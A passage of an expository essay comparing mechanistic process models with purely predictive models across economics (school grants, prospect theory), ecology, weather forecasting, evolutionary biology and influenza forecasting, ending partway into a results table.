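The long-run simulation is limited in a different way: it involves no grants. It tests whether a method can predict what happens to a family over many years when each year's prediction depends on the one before. To do this with machine learning, Chen had to add separate models of income, pregnancy and failure at school, and their errors accumulated. The income model's typical error was several times the size of the grant. The structural model's errors were smaller because its assumptions about what families can choose limited how far a simulated history could drift. But C4.5 came close to the structural model on average, so the result does not show that every output model fails at this task.

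### From Mexico to Morocco

Both of these comparisons were made within one set of Mexican villages. A government elsewhere has a harder problem. It can use the results of Mexico's experiment and hope that its own families respond the same way, or it can build a process model from data on its own families, who have never received a grant.

Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, compared these options for Morocco, where a randomized trial of the Tayssir program later measured the actual effects. They used each method to decide, for every type of child, whether a grant would be worth its cost, and scored the method by the resulting policy.

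The cost matters because a grant also goes to children who would have attended anyway. Gechter and colleagues valued an extra year of school at about $1,000 in future earnings, and a year of grants for an enrolled child aged 10 or over cost 0.15 times that. In Mexico, grants raised the enrollment of 10-year-old boys from 96% to 97%. This gain of 1 percentage point was worth less than the grants, which cost the equivalent of about 15 points (0.15 × 97). For 14-year-old boys, grants raised enrollment from 60% to 74%, and the gain of 14 points exceeded the cost of about 11.

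The four methods were:

- **Age-sex extrapolation** took the average effect for each age and sex in Mexico and assumed it would be the same in Morocco.
- **A random forest** also extrapolated from the Mexican experiment but distinguished children by many more traits, such as their years of schooling and their parents' education.
- **A static structural model** applied Todd and Wolpin's matching of wages and incomes to Moroccan families without grants.
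- **A dynamic structural model**, also fitted to Moroccan families without grants, represented parents who weigh a child's wage now against the value of more schooling later.

The first two are output models of the grant's effect. They had seen real responses to grants, but in another country. The structural models had seen the right country but no grants. The last column of the table gives the gain in enrollment after costs, in percentage points, compared with age-sex extrapolation:

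| Recommendation | Share of children offered grants | Gain compared with age-sex extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Age-sex extrapolation | 13% | 0 |
| Dynamic structural model | 0.1% | −0.4 |
| Random forest | 38% | −1.8 |
| Static structural model | 45% | −4.6 |
| Grants for every child | 100% | −6.5 |

The simplest method ranked first. Gechter and colleagues think the random forest picked up distinctions peculiar to PROGRESA in Mexico. Its safeguards against overfitting could not detect this, because they tested its predictions only on other Mexican children. The static structural model overestimated the effects of the grants, probably because its estimate of how attendance varies with wages and income was too erratic.

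The dynamic model's result is statistically indistinguishable from that of age-sex extrapolation, but this is weaker support for the model than it seems. The model predicted reasonable effects that were almost always too small to justify the cost, so it recommended grants for almost nobody. Someone who advised against all grants without using a model would have earned the same score and done about as well as the best method.

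In a survey of the field, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) summarizes this study as finding that structural models give better policy recommendations in new places than black-box methods (flexible methods, such as random forests, whose inner workings are hard to interpret). The study's own tables are less favorable to structural models. One structural model did better than the random forest, the other did clearly worse, and the best-performing method was not a structural model. Gechter and colleagues describe the results as preliminary because they come from one pair of countries out of seven settings for which they had gathered data.

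### Choices between gambles

With only one pair of countries, it is hard to tell whether a method is good or just lucky. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 44 groups of experimental subjects, or subject pools, which provide many more pairs. The people in each pool had stated how much various gambles were worth to them. For example, a person might say that a 50% chance of $10 was worth as much as $3 for certain. The task was to predict these values from the prizes and the probabilities.

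Their main economic model was cumulative prospect theory. For a gamble that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, where both prizes are gains and z₁ is the larger, the theory gives the value

W(p) × z₁^α + (1 − W(p)) × z₂^α

The exponent α sets how quickly each extra dollar loses value as a prize grows. If α is 0.5, a prize of $100 counts for only twice as much as one of $25. α applies to gains, and a second parameter plays the same role for losses. The function W replaces the true probability with the weight a person gives it, and two more parameters set its shape. Prospect theory is a thin process model because it leaves out most of what happens in a person's head, but its parts stand for how people value money and treat risk. Andrews and colleagues compared it with expected utility theory, which uses the true probabilities and has one parameter here. They also compared it with two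 black boxes, a random forest and kernel regression.

They first fitted each method and tested it on held-out data from the same pool. Both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin over prospect theory was small. Its error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, compared with 1.21 times for expected utility.

Two measures that Liang describes help to interpret such results. *Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement over a crude baseline that a model delivers:

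completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

If a crude guess has an error of 10, the best possible prediction from the same information has an error of 4, and the model has an error of 5.5, then the model is 75% complete. Researchers usually estimate the lowest achievable error with a flexible black-box model. Prospect theory is nearly complete for gambles with two outcomes. Economic models do much worse on some other tasks, such as predicting people's first moves in an unfamiliar game.

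High completeness is impressive only if the model could have fit poorly. *Restrictiveness* measures how limited a model is by fitting it to randomly generated patterns of behavior. A model scores 0 if it can fit any pattern and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than the baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome gambles, so its good fit there may reflect flexibility more than a correct account of how people choose.

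Neither measure shows how a model will do with new people and new gambles. To find out, Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for every pair of pools. They divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the second pool itself. A normalized error of 1 therefore means that the method predicted the second pool as well as the best method fitted to that pool.

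The 5th and 95th percentiles of this normalized error were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The forest's error was sometimes far above prospect theory's and rarely far below it. So although the forest was slightly more accurate within a pool, it could make large errors outside it.

The forest's poor performance does not seem to come mainly from memorizing quirks of the people it was fitted to. Andrews and colleagues could check this because 30 of their pools came from a single study that used almost exactly the same gambles in 30 countries. Across those pools, the range of errors before normalization was practically the same for all the methods. The normalized errors still differed somewhat, but much less than in the earlier comparison. The people still differed from pool to pool, so if their quirks were the main problem, the forest should have done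 badly here too.

The kind of distribution shift had changed. When only the people differ, there is concept shift, and both methods are equally wrong because both predict that the new people will behave like the old ones. Prospect theory doesn't explain why people in one country are more cautious than people in another. When the gambles differ too, there is also covariate shift, and the methods have to extrapolate to prizes and probabilities missing from their data.

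Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which expected utility theory and a decision tree both learn from one observation, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. In a second pool, people value the same gamble at $4, so both models predict $3 and are off by $1. In a third pool, people value a new gamble at $11. It pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The tree has learned only one value, so it predicts $3 again. Expected utility theory uses the first observation to estimate how cautious people are, and from that predicts a little under $11 for the new gamble.

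The advantage thus comes from the theory's assumption that the same attitude to money applies to all gambles. This assumption need not be exactly right to be useful, only closer to the truth than the forest's implicit assumption that unfamiliar gambles are worth about the same as the nearest familiar ones.

If this explanation is correct, the gambles alone should be enough to predict when the forest will do badly. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's from features of the two sets of gambles, without using anyone's answers. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than always guessing the average ratio. The most useful single feature was whether the larger prize varied in the pool used for fitting. In the three pools where the larger prize did not vary, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared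 with about 1.4 times in the others. Fitting the methods to three pools at once, which gave the forest a wider range of gambles, also narrowed the gap.

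## Animal populations and weather, where the mechanism is already known

Nobody knows the exact formula by which a Mexican family weighs schooling against wages, but scientists have much better equations for the weather and for some animal populations. For simulated populations they have the true equations, because they wrote them. Even so, models fitted to past data have sometimes forecast better than process models in both fields.

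### Forecasting a chaotic population

The logistic map is one of the simplest models of a population. If N is the population now, r its growth rate and K a limit set by the environment, the population one time step later is

r × N × (1 − N/K)

When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a constant level. For most values above about 3.57, it is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting population grow into large ones. With r = 3.7, two populations that start at 30% and 31% of K are at 74% and 40% of K eight steps later.

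In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) tested whether a correct process model would forecast such populations better than methods that contain no biology. They used simulated data from four population models, including the logistic map, and seven series of laboratory flour beetle counts. For the simulated populations, the process model used the same equations that generated the data, so only the parameters were unknown. The researchers estimated these with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that samples many possible parameter values and favors those that fit the data well.

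Of the competing methods, state-space reconstruction gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, even when it used the record of only one variable from a system with several. This output model takes the last few counts, finds earlier stretches of the record that resemble them, and averages what came next. The fitted process models forecast poorly because their estimated parameters were often far from the true values.

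Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, blamed the fitting procedure. If a chaotic population varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, a model that always predicts the average has a typical error of σ. The true model produces a population that varies just as much, but chaos magnifies a small error in the starting count, so after a few steps the simulated and real populations are effectively unrelated. The variances of two unrelated series add up, so the true model's typical error is √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.41σ. Over a long record, the procedure therefore selects a wrong growth rate at which the population is stable, and treats the real fluctuations as counting errors. Wood (2010), in *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems*, had already warned that conventional measures of fit fail for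 chaotic populations.

Hartig and Dormann's remedy was to cut a record of 50 steps into ten pieces of five and fit the same equations to all the pieces, each with its own starting value. Small errors then have little time to grow through chaos. In tests on 50 simulated records of the logistic map with r = 3.7, the estimates of r were almost unbiased, and the forecasts were nearly as good as those made with the true parameters. Short-term errors were also smaller than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods. In effect, the remedy fits the process model to short stretches of data, which state-space reconstruction also uses.

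The remedy has been shown to work only for the simplest of the four models. Hartig and Dormann also gave their procedure the true size of the random disturbances to population growth, which an ecologist in the field would not know.

Perretti and colleagues replied that the "true model" is a myth, since nobody has the correct equations outside a simulation. That is a good reason to expect models of wild populations to be misspecified, but it does not support the original claim, which was about a correctly specified model.

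A later response, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, defends process models on different grounds. An ecologist can check whether a fitted process model generates data like the real data, and a mismatch is a warning that its forecasts may fail. The article argues that model-free forecasts come with no such warning. Ecologists can estimate the accuracy of those forecasts from held-out data, but the estimate holds only while the population keeps behaving as it did.

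### Wild populations

Neither approach is consistently better at forecasting wild populations. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that the method developed by Sugihara's team predicted the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other. For Canadian lynx, a process model of predators and prey did better. According to *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012), its typical error was 1,480 animals, compared with 1,600 for the standard time-series model. The standard model had more than twice as many parameters and had been fitted to the whole record, including the years it was supposed to predict. When it was fitted only to the first 80 years, its forecasts for the next 34 soon flattened out at the average.

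The best forecast is often trivial. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, a review, cites a comparison of forecasting methods for wild populations in which the most accurate method was to use the latest count as the forecast. According to the review, process models should be preferable in new conditions, other things being equal.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) replaces some of a process model's equations with patterns taken from the data, so that fewer uncertain parameters need estimating. In tests on simulated systems and flour beetles, this improved short-term forecasts when the parameters were very uncertain. Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 series of beetle counts in *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and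 non-mechanistic models*.

### A better forecast and a worse fishery

Fishery managers use forecasts to decide how much fishing to allow. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager who chooses between two models of a fish stock. Each year the manager counts the fish and sets the catch that would be best if the chosen model were true. Model 2 forecast the stock far better than model 1, with and without fishing. Yet managing by model 2 left fewer fish and earned much less money.

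The explanation is that the best policy depends on only one feature of the model, the stock size at which the population grows fastest. If future catches count as much as present ones, the manager should leave that many fish in the water each year and catch the growth. The following invented figures, in thousands of tonnes, show how the better forecaster can get this feature wrong:

| Stock left after fishing | True yearly growth | Growth in model 1 | Growth in model 2 |
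|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 30 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| 50 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| 60 | 15 | 7 | 11 |

Model 1 always underestimates growth by 8, but its predicted growth peaks at a stock of 50, as true growth does. A manager who trusts it leaves a stock of 50, expects to catch 9 a year and catches 17. Model 2 is never off by more than 5, but its predicted growth peaks at a stock of 30. A manager who trusts it leaves 30, expects to catch 14 a year and catches exactly 14 every year, so the manager cannot tell from the records that 17 was possible.

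In Boettiger's simulations, learning from the data led to worse results. One manager began 99% confident in model 1 and updated this belief after each count. After one update, the manager was nearly certain of model 2, and the fishery earned 58% less than it would have using model 1 alone. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss was 32%.

A second example involves striped bass, cormorants and the herring that both eat. The simulated ecosystem had five species, and the manager had to choose between two simplified models with three species each. Policies were scored on a mix of catches and cormorant conservation. The model that accurately predicted bass and cormorant numbers led to a policy that achieved 38% of the best possible score. The less accurate model led to a policy that achieved almost all of the best possible score.

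All of these candidates were process models, so process models can also lead a manager into the trap. Boettiger warns, however, that choosing methods like state-space reconstruction purely for their forecasting scores may make the trap more likely. One way out is to try a policy that none of the models recommends. In the table, a manager who reduced fishing until the stock reached 50 would see it grow by 17, rather than the 12 that model 2 predicts. Such experiments have drawbacks, and simulations cannot show how often real managers are in this position.

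### Weather forecasting with and without the equations

A physical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which forecasters get by combining new observations with their previous forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a box.

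The atmosphere is chaotic too. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble of many calculations with slightly different starting conditions and turn the spread of results into probabilities. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott, 2017) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did this with about 50 runs and more than 10 million observations a day. Its seven-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts were 20 years earlier.

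A learned weather model is an output model. Its developers train a neural network on a long record of past weather to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one or two before it, often six or twelve hours earlier. To forecast ten days ahead, they feed each prediction back into the network. The model does not contain the physical equations, although the network may have learned something that resembles the physics.

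These models still depend on physical ones. Most are trained on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of the weather since 1940, which uses a physical model to fill the gaps between old observations. Their forecasts also usually start from the same estimate of current conditions that physical forecasts use.

The approach works partly because there is so much data. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals makes about 58,000 global maps, and a typical map has a million grid points. The same physical laws apply to air everywhere, so a network can use past weather over one ocean to predict weather over another. The network also doesn't need separate formulas for clouds, since it learns their effects from the record. Most of next week's weather will resemble something in that record.

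In December 2024 Google DeepMind published results for GenCast, a learned model that produces ensemble forecasts. It beat the European Centre's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. The Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than physical models on many measures.

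### Removing the strongest cyclones

Average scores like these reveal little about the rarest storms, and a random split of the record can put similarly extreme storms in both the training and test data, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, deliberately created the missing distribution shift. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale of wind speed. Other versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

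All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a standard test would not have shown that anything was missing. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, because it had not learned from weaker storms how stronger ones behave. The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

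A later study by some of the same researchers found the same pattern in a real event. GraphCast, another learned model, forecast Dubai's April 2024 storm eight days ahead, even though the storm brought twice as much rain as any in that region in the model's training data. The researchers found that GraphCast had drawn on similar storms in other parts of the world, an ability they call translocation. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

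Physical models have no special difficulty with storms near the limits of the historical record, because the same equations of motion apply to a category 5 storm and a light wind. They have other problems with strong cyclones, such as grid boxes too large to represent the narrow ring of fastest wind.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather tests forecasting models without anyone having to edit the data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that the European Centre's main physical model had smaller errors than leading learned models on record heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to predict weather that was too moderate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) notes that this shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the margin by which a record is broken. It attributes the problem to the training data and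 the error measure that training minimizes, rather than to the network's design.

The error measure affects which forecast a network learns to give. Suppose tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 38°C and a 20% chance of being 44°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39.2°C. A network trained to minimize squared error will learn to give that forecast, even if it has correctly learned that 44°C is possible. If the old record was 40°C, the network will seem unable to predict a new one.

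*Beyond the record* (2026) therefore proposes a fairer test of whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability. Models that produce ensembles do well on this test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared them with the European Centre's physical ensemble on extreme heat over land. The learned models missed far fewer records, and their probabilities matched how often extremes occurred. This held even after the physical forecasts were statistically corrected.

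Learned ensembles also do well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast and two other models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use beat the physical ensemble by more near cyclones than they did worldwide. But the storms they predicted were still about as strong as those in ERA5, even after fine-tuning on more detailed data. ERA5 makes strong cyclones too weak, so the models seem to have learned this error from it.

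These results do not contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because the newer models' training data still included strong cyclones, and a record temperature in one place may be normal in another. The better scores show that learned models can forecast extremes well when the training data contain comparable events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* explicitly leaves open whether they can forecast a storm stronger than any in those data.

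Hybrid models are designed to use equations where they are reliable. NeuralGCM, which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2024, calculates the large-scale motion of the air from physics and uses a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Its forecasts for up to 15 days ahead were about as accurate as those of the European Centre's ensemble. Even with its physics equations, it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates in its developers' tests.

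*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a learned model to quickly forecast which simulations are heading toward an extreme event, then continues those simulations with a physical climate model. The learned model saves computing time, and the physical model's equations still generate the extremes.

### When is a purely predictive model best?

Northcott, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists should put predictive success ahead of theory. In Northcott's view, a causal model should be trusted only if it has succeeded empirically, either in the case at hand or in relevant experiments elsewhere. Many social scientists accept poor predictions because they hope a causal model will at least explain what happened, but Northcott argues that a model without empirical success neither predicts nor explains. When causal models fail and a purely predictive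 model works, the predictive model is therefore better, even though it doesn't explain.

One of his examples is the 2012 American presidential election, in which several forecasters who combined opinion polls correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Models based on causes such as economic growth typically miss the governing party's share of the vote by 2 to 3 percentage points, an error often large enough to get the winner wrong. Modelers also disagree about which causes matter, and fewer than 20 past elections have good enough data, which is too few to settle the question.

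The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two methods use different information. A poll on the eve of an election measures the outcome almost directly, while a model based on economic growth can forecast the result months earlier. Northcott acknowledges that polls are less accurate further from the election and that other information can then improve on them.

Northcott's other main example is the physical model used to forecast the weather. He shows that forecasters adjusted it by trial and error. A more realistic treatment of how mountains slow the wind made winter winds in the Northern Hemisphere too strong, so they doubled the height used in that calculation, which was less realistic but worked better. They also left the interaction between ocean and atmosphere out of one version because including it made the results slightly worse. Northcott considers the resulting model purely predictive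 because nobody can give every term a causal meaning. But most of the model is still physics, so the example mainly supports using data to correct a process model.

Learned weather models are a better example for Northcott's argument, because they left out the equations and predicted better, but they became competitive only after he wrote. The missing cyclones illustrate a weakness he anticipated when he conceded that purely predictive success is hard to carry over to new cases.

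The dispute over chaotic populations shows a risk in following his advice too quickly. Perretti and colleagues had a process model with the right structure, but it forecast badly because of how its parameters were estimated. A scientist who judged the model by those forecasts would have dropped the correct equations.

Northcott adds that purely predictive models can also guide action. Doctors use some chemotherapy drugs without knowing how they work. But doctors are justified in using such a drug because they have given it to patients and observed the results. The fishery manager who trusts model 2 has no comparable evidence about leaving more fish in the sea, because no one has tried that policy.

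## Predicting the products of evolution

Biologists know a lot about natural selection, the process that shaped animals' behavior. If a behavior strongly affects how many descendants an animal leaves, they can sometimes work out from this what the behavior should be. They can do this for an insect even though nobody can compute its behavior from its genes and nerves, the way forecasters compute the weather from equations for the motion of the air.

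### Sex ratios in wasps

Most animals have about as many sons as daughters, and Ronald Fisher explained why. When males are scarce, a newborn male will, on average, have more offspring than a newborn female. Parents who tend to have sons therefore get more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same argument applies when females are scarce.

In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) pointed out that Fisher's argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. In many small wasps, however, one or more mothers lay their eggs in a single fig or fly pupa, the offspring mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters leave. A mother gains little from having many sons, because they compete with each other for the same few females. Biologists call this local mate competition.

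Suppose two mothers share a host and have 20 offspring each. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are a third of the males and mate with a third of the 25 females, so she scores 15 + 8.3 = 23.3. If both mothers have 5 sons, each scores 30, and a mother who switched to 4 or 6 sons would score slightly less.

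The general case works the same way. Let n mothers have equally many offspring, and let one of them produce a fraction x of sons while the others produce a fraction r. Per offspring, her score is

W = (1 − x) + x × (n − S)/S, where S = x + (n − 1)r

The first term counts her daughters, and the second gives her sons their share of all the females on the host. This simplifies to

W = 1 − 2x + nx/(x + (n − 1)r)

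The ratio r is stable if a mother who already produces it cannot gain by changing x slightly. The slope of W must therefore be zero at x = r:

−2 + (n − 1)/(nr) = 0, so r = (n − 1)/2n

As the number of mothers grows, r approaches Fisher's one half. With one mother, r is zero, which Hamilton took to mean that she should produce just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

Wasps need a correction, because their males develop from unfertilized eggs. Under this system, inbreeding makes daughters genetically closer to their mother but not sons, so selection favors daughters a little more. If every host has n mothers, the formula is multiplied by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). The last column of the table gives typical figures for fig wasps from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*:

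| Mothers | Sons, Hamilton's formula | Sons, corrected for wasps | Sons, typical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |

A more careful comparison also shows the predicted pattern but a worse fit. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, reviewed 36 sets of counts from 25 species. They used Allen Herre's version of the formula, which accounts for variation in the number of mothers per fig. The proportion of sons almost always rose with the number of mothers, but on average it was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, had already found fewer sons than predicted in fig wasps.

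The 10% for single mothers isn't a real test of the theory, because the theory doesn't predict how many sons are enough. Male fig wasps also have to chew an exit hole for the females. In one species, a lone male manages this 63% of the time, and four males manage it 89% of the time.

Parasitoid wasps, whose larvae feed on other insects, provide a different test. When a second mother arrives at a host that another has already used, her best ratio depends on how many eggs she adds. If the first mother left 2 sons and 18 daughters, the scoring rule above gives these results for the second:

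| Eggs the second mother lays | Best number of sons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 |

John Werren reported in 1980 that second mothers of the parasitoid *Nasonia vitripennis* do produce a higher proportion of sons when they lay relatively few eggs. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to identify each mother's offspring in the wild. The sex ratio of a mother's offspring varied with her share of the eggs on the host, and the number of mothers in the area had no direct effect.

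These predictions needed no knowledge of wasp genes. Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011) note in *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* that biologists understand the selection on sex ratios much better than the genetics. They found one region of the wasp's genome that affects the ratio, and three others with weaker effects.

Some predictions still depend on the mechanism. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015), Wang, Sun and colleagues killed mothers of five species after one hour of laying. Their offspring were 66–70% male, compared with 14–21% for mothers that lived out their lives. Mothers evidently lay most of their sons first. If a crowded fig runs out of room, the eggs left unlaid would mostly have been daughters, so the proportion of sons rises even if no mother responds to her rivals.

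A made-up example shows how closely this simple rule can imitate Hamilton's formula. Suppose a fig has room for 100 eggs, and each mother lays 10 sons and then only daughters. One mother produces 10% sons, two together produce 20% and four produce 40%. But ten mothers produce only sons, while Hamilton's formula never goes above 50%. Real fig wasps do produce mostly sons when experimenters crowd them beyond anything found in nature. Still, the rule isn't the whole explanation, because Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which each mother lays more sons when she shares a fig.

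### A hypothetical mammal

Hamilton's formula gives numbers, but reasoning about selection can also suggest what kind of animal should exist. The best-known example is the naked mole-rat. In a eusocial species, such as the honeybee, a queen reproduces and sterile workers help her. In the early 1970s biologists knew of no eusocial vertebrate.

Many biologists explained eusociality in bees and ants by the unusually close relatedness of sisters. Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, argued in 1974 that parental care in a protected nest mattered more than relatedness, according to Gadagkar (2021), in *More Fun Than Fun: The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*. Critics replied that birds and mammals care for their young too, so some of them should have become eusocial.

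Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, recounts how Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like. He reasoned from termites that live inside logs. Their nest is safe, can expand, and has plenty of food they can reach with little risk. A log is too small for a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, and was probably a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because scattered food favors living alone. Plants grow such tubers where wet and dry seasons alternate, and hard clay keeps out digging predators. This pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa. The animal's main predator would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but can be stopped by one or two defenders.

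Alexander described this animal in lectures at seven universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last university Braude lists, in Flagstaff, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told Alexander that he had perfectly described the naked mole-rat and suggested that he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the species. According to Braude, nothing was then known about the species' social system. Jarvis reported in *Science* in 1981 that naked mole-rats live in eusocial colonies.

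Alexander asked what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one existed. He did not predict that the species existed, although the story is often told as if he had. Specialists already knew where the naked mole-rat lived and what it ate, so those matches were new only to Alexander. The 12 features on Braude's list are also not 12 independent successes, because several follow from others, as being a mammal follows from being a rodent.

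The successful prediction that an animal with this way of life would have a queen and workers is impressive, but it is a single case. To measure how reliable the reasoning is, a biologist would have to find all the species that fit the description and count how many are eusocial. Braude was also writing two decades later, in reply to claims that evolutionary biology cannot predict anything, and he cites no written version of the list from before Vaughan's remark.

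### The breeder's equation

Farmers and biologists often want to know how fast a trait will change over the next generation. For this they use an output model, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the animals that become parents, weighted by their number of offspring, and its average in the whole population. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited differences that parents pass on reliably. Biologists estimate it from how closely relatives resemble each other. R is the resulting change in the population's average. The equation doesn't represent particular genes or why some animals have more offspring.

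Suppose mice weigh 40 g on average and the parents of the next generation average 43 g. *Bigger Is Fitter*, a study of wild rodents, reports that the heritability of body mass averages 0.33 across 151 estimates. With that figure, R = 0.33 × 3 g ≈ 1 g, so the next generation should average about 41 g.

According to *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, the equation is usually fairly accurate in breeding and in selection experiments but much less so in the wild. Heavier animals nearly always appear to have an advantage, and mass is heritable, so wild animals should be rapidly getting bigger, but mostly they aren't. The rodents in *Bigger Is Fitter* were even evolving toward lower mass. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* (O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues, 2019) found that a heritable trait of Atlantic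 salmon did not change, although selection appeared to favor it.

One reason is that a breeder chooses the parents by their weight, while in nature something else may cause both weight and success. Mice that happen to live where food is plentiful will be heavier and have more young. S is still 3 g and h² is still 0.33, so the equation still predicts a gain of 1 g. But if food accounts for the whole link between weight and number of offspring, the true response is zero. This is the same mistake as judging how a price rise affects sales from markets where strong demand pushed up both.

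Predicted changes may also fail to appear because genes that increase weight reduce survival in some other way. Heritability and the strength of selection may both vary with conditions, with selection strongest when heritability is low. Or a population may evolve as predicted while a worsening environment hides the change. For example, if genes for larger bodies spread while food is getting scarcer, the animals may not grow any larger.

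Biologists can avoid the first problem by estimating directly how the inherited part of a trait varies with the number of offspring. This estimate needs more data and is often imprecise. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* reports that the breeder's equation predicted a change of −0.018 standard deviations per generation in the spring arrival date of common terns, where a negative change means earlier arrival. The direct method gave −0.001, with a plausible range from −0.084 to 0.021. Both predictions were broadly in line with the estimated genetic change. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* also reports a reasonable match for the date when red deer give birth, with the caveat that it may be partly a coincidence.

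### Forecasting influenza

Influenza evolves fast enough for researchers to test forecasts every year. Antibodies from past infections and vaccines recognize hemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface. In A/H3N2, the fastest-evolving seasonal type, hemagglutinin accumulates three or four amino acid changes a year. The World Health Organization has to choose a vaccine strain about 12 months before the season's peak. Perofsky and Nelson (2020) write in *The challenges of vaccine strain selection* that influenza vaccines have the lowest and most variable performance of any vaccine licensed in the United States.

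In 2014 two groups published different ways of forecasting which influenza strains would spread. Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig built a process model of selection. It gives each strain a fitness f and multiplies the strain's current frequency by e^f to get its relative frequency a year later. If two strains are equally common now and one's fitness is higher by 1, the model predicts that the fitter strain will make up e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the pair a year later. Fitness rises with changes at epitope sites, where antibodies bind, because these changes help the virus escape immunity. It falls with changes elsewhere, which are more likely to damage the protein, an effect biologists call mutational load.

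Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman used the shape of the virus's family tree instead. A strain from a part of the tree that has recently branched a lot is probably spreading well, whatever the reason. Their method is close to an output model, although it relies on a general theory that fitter lineages branch faster. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, Łuksza and Lässig correctly identified 93% of the clades (groups of related strains) that would grow and 76% of those that would decline. The tree-shape method did about as well.

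Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, tested both ideas on the same data. They measured the average number of amino acids by which the predicted virus population differed from the real one a year later. If half the predicted viruses are right and the others are each off by 4 amino acids, the error is 2. They developed the models on data from 1990 to 2015 and kept the next four years for a final test:

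| Method | Error, 1990–2015 | Error, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 6.40 | 6.82 |
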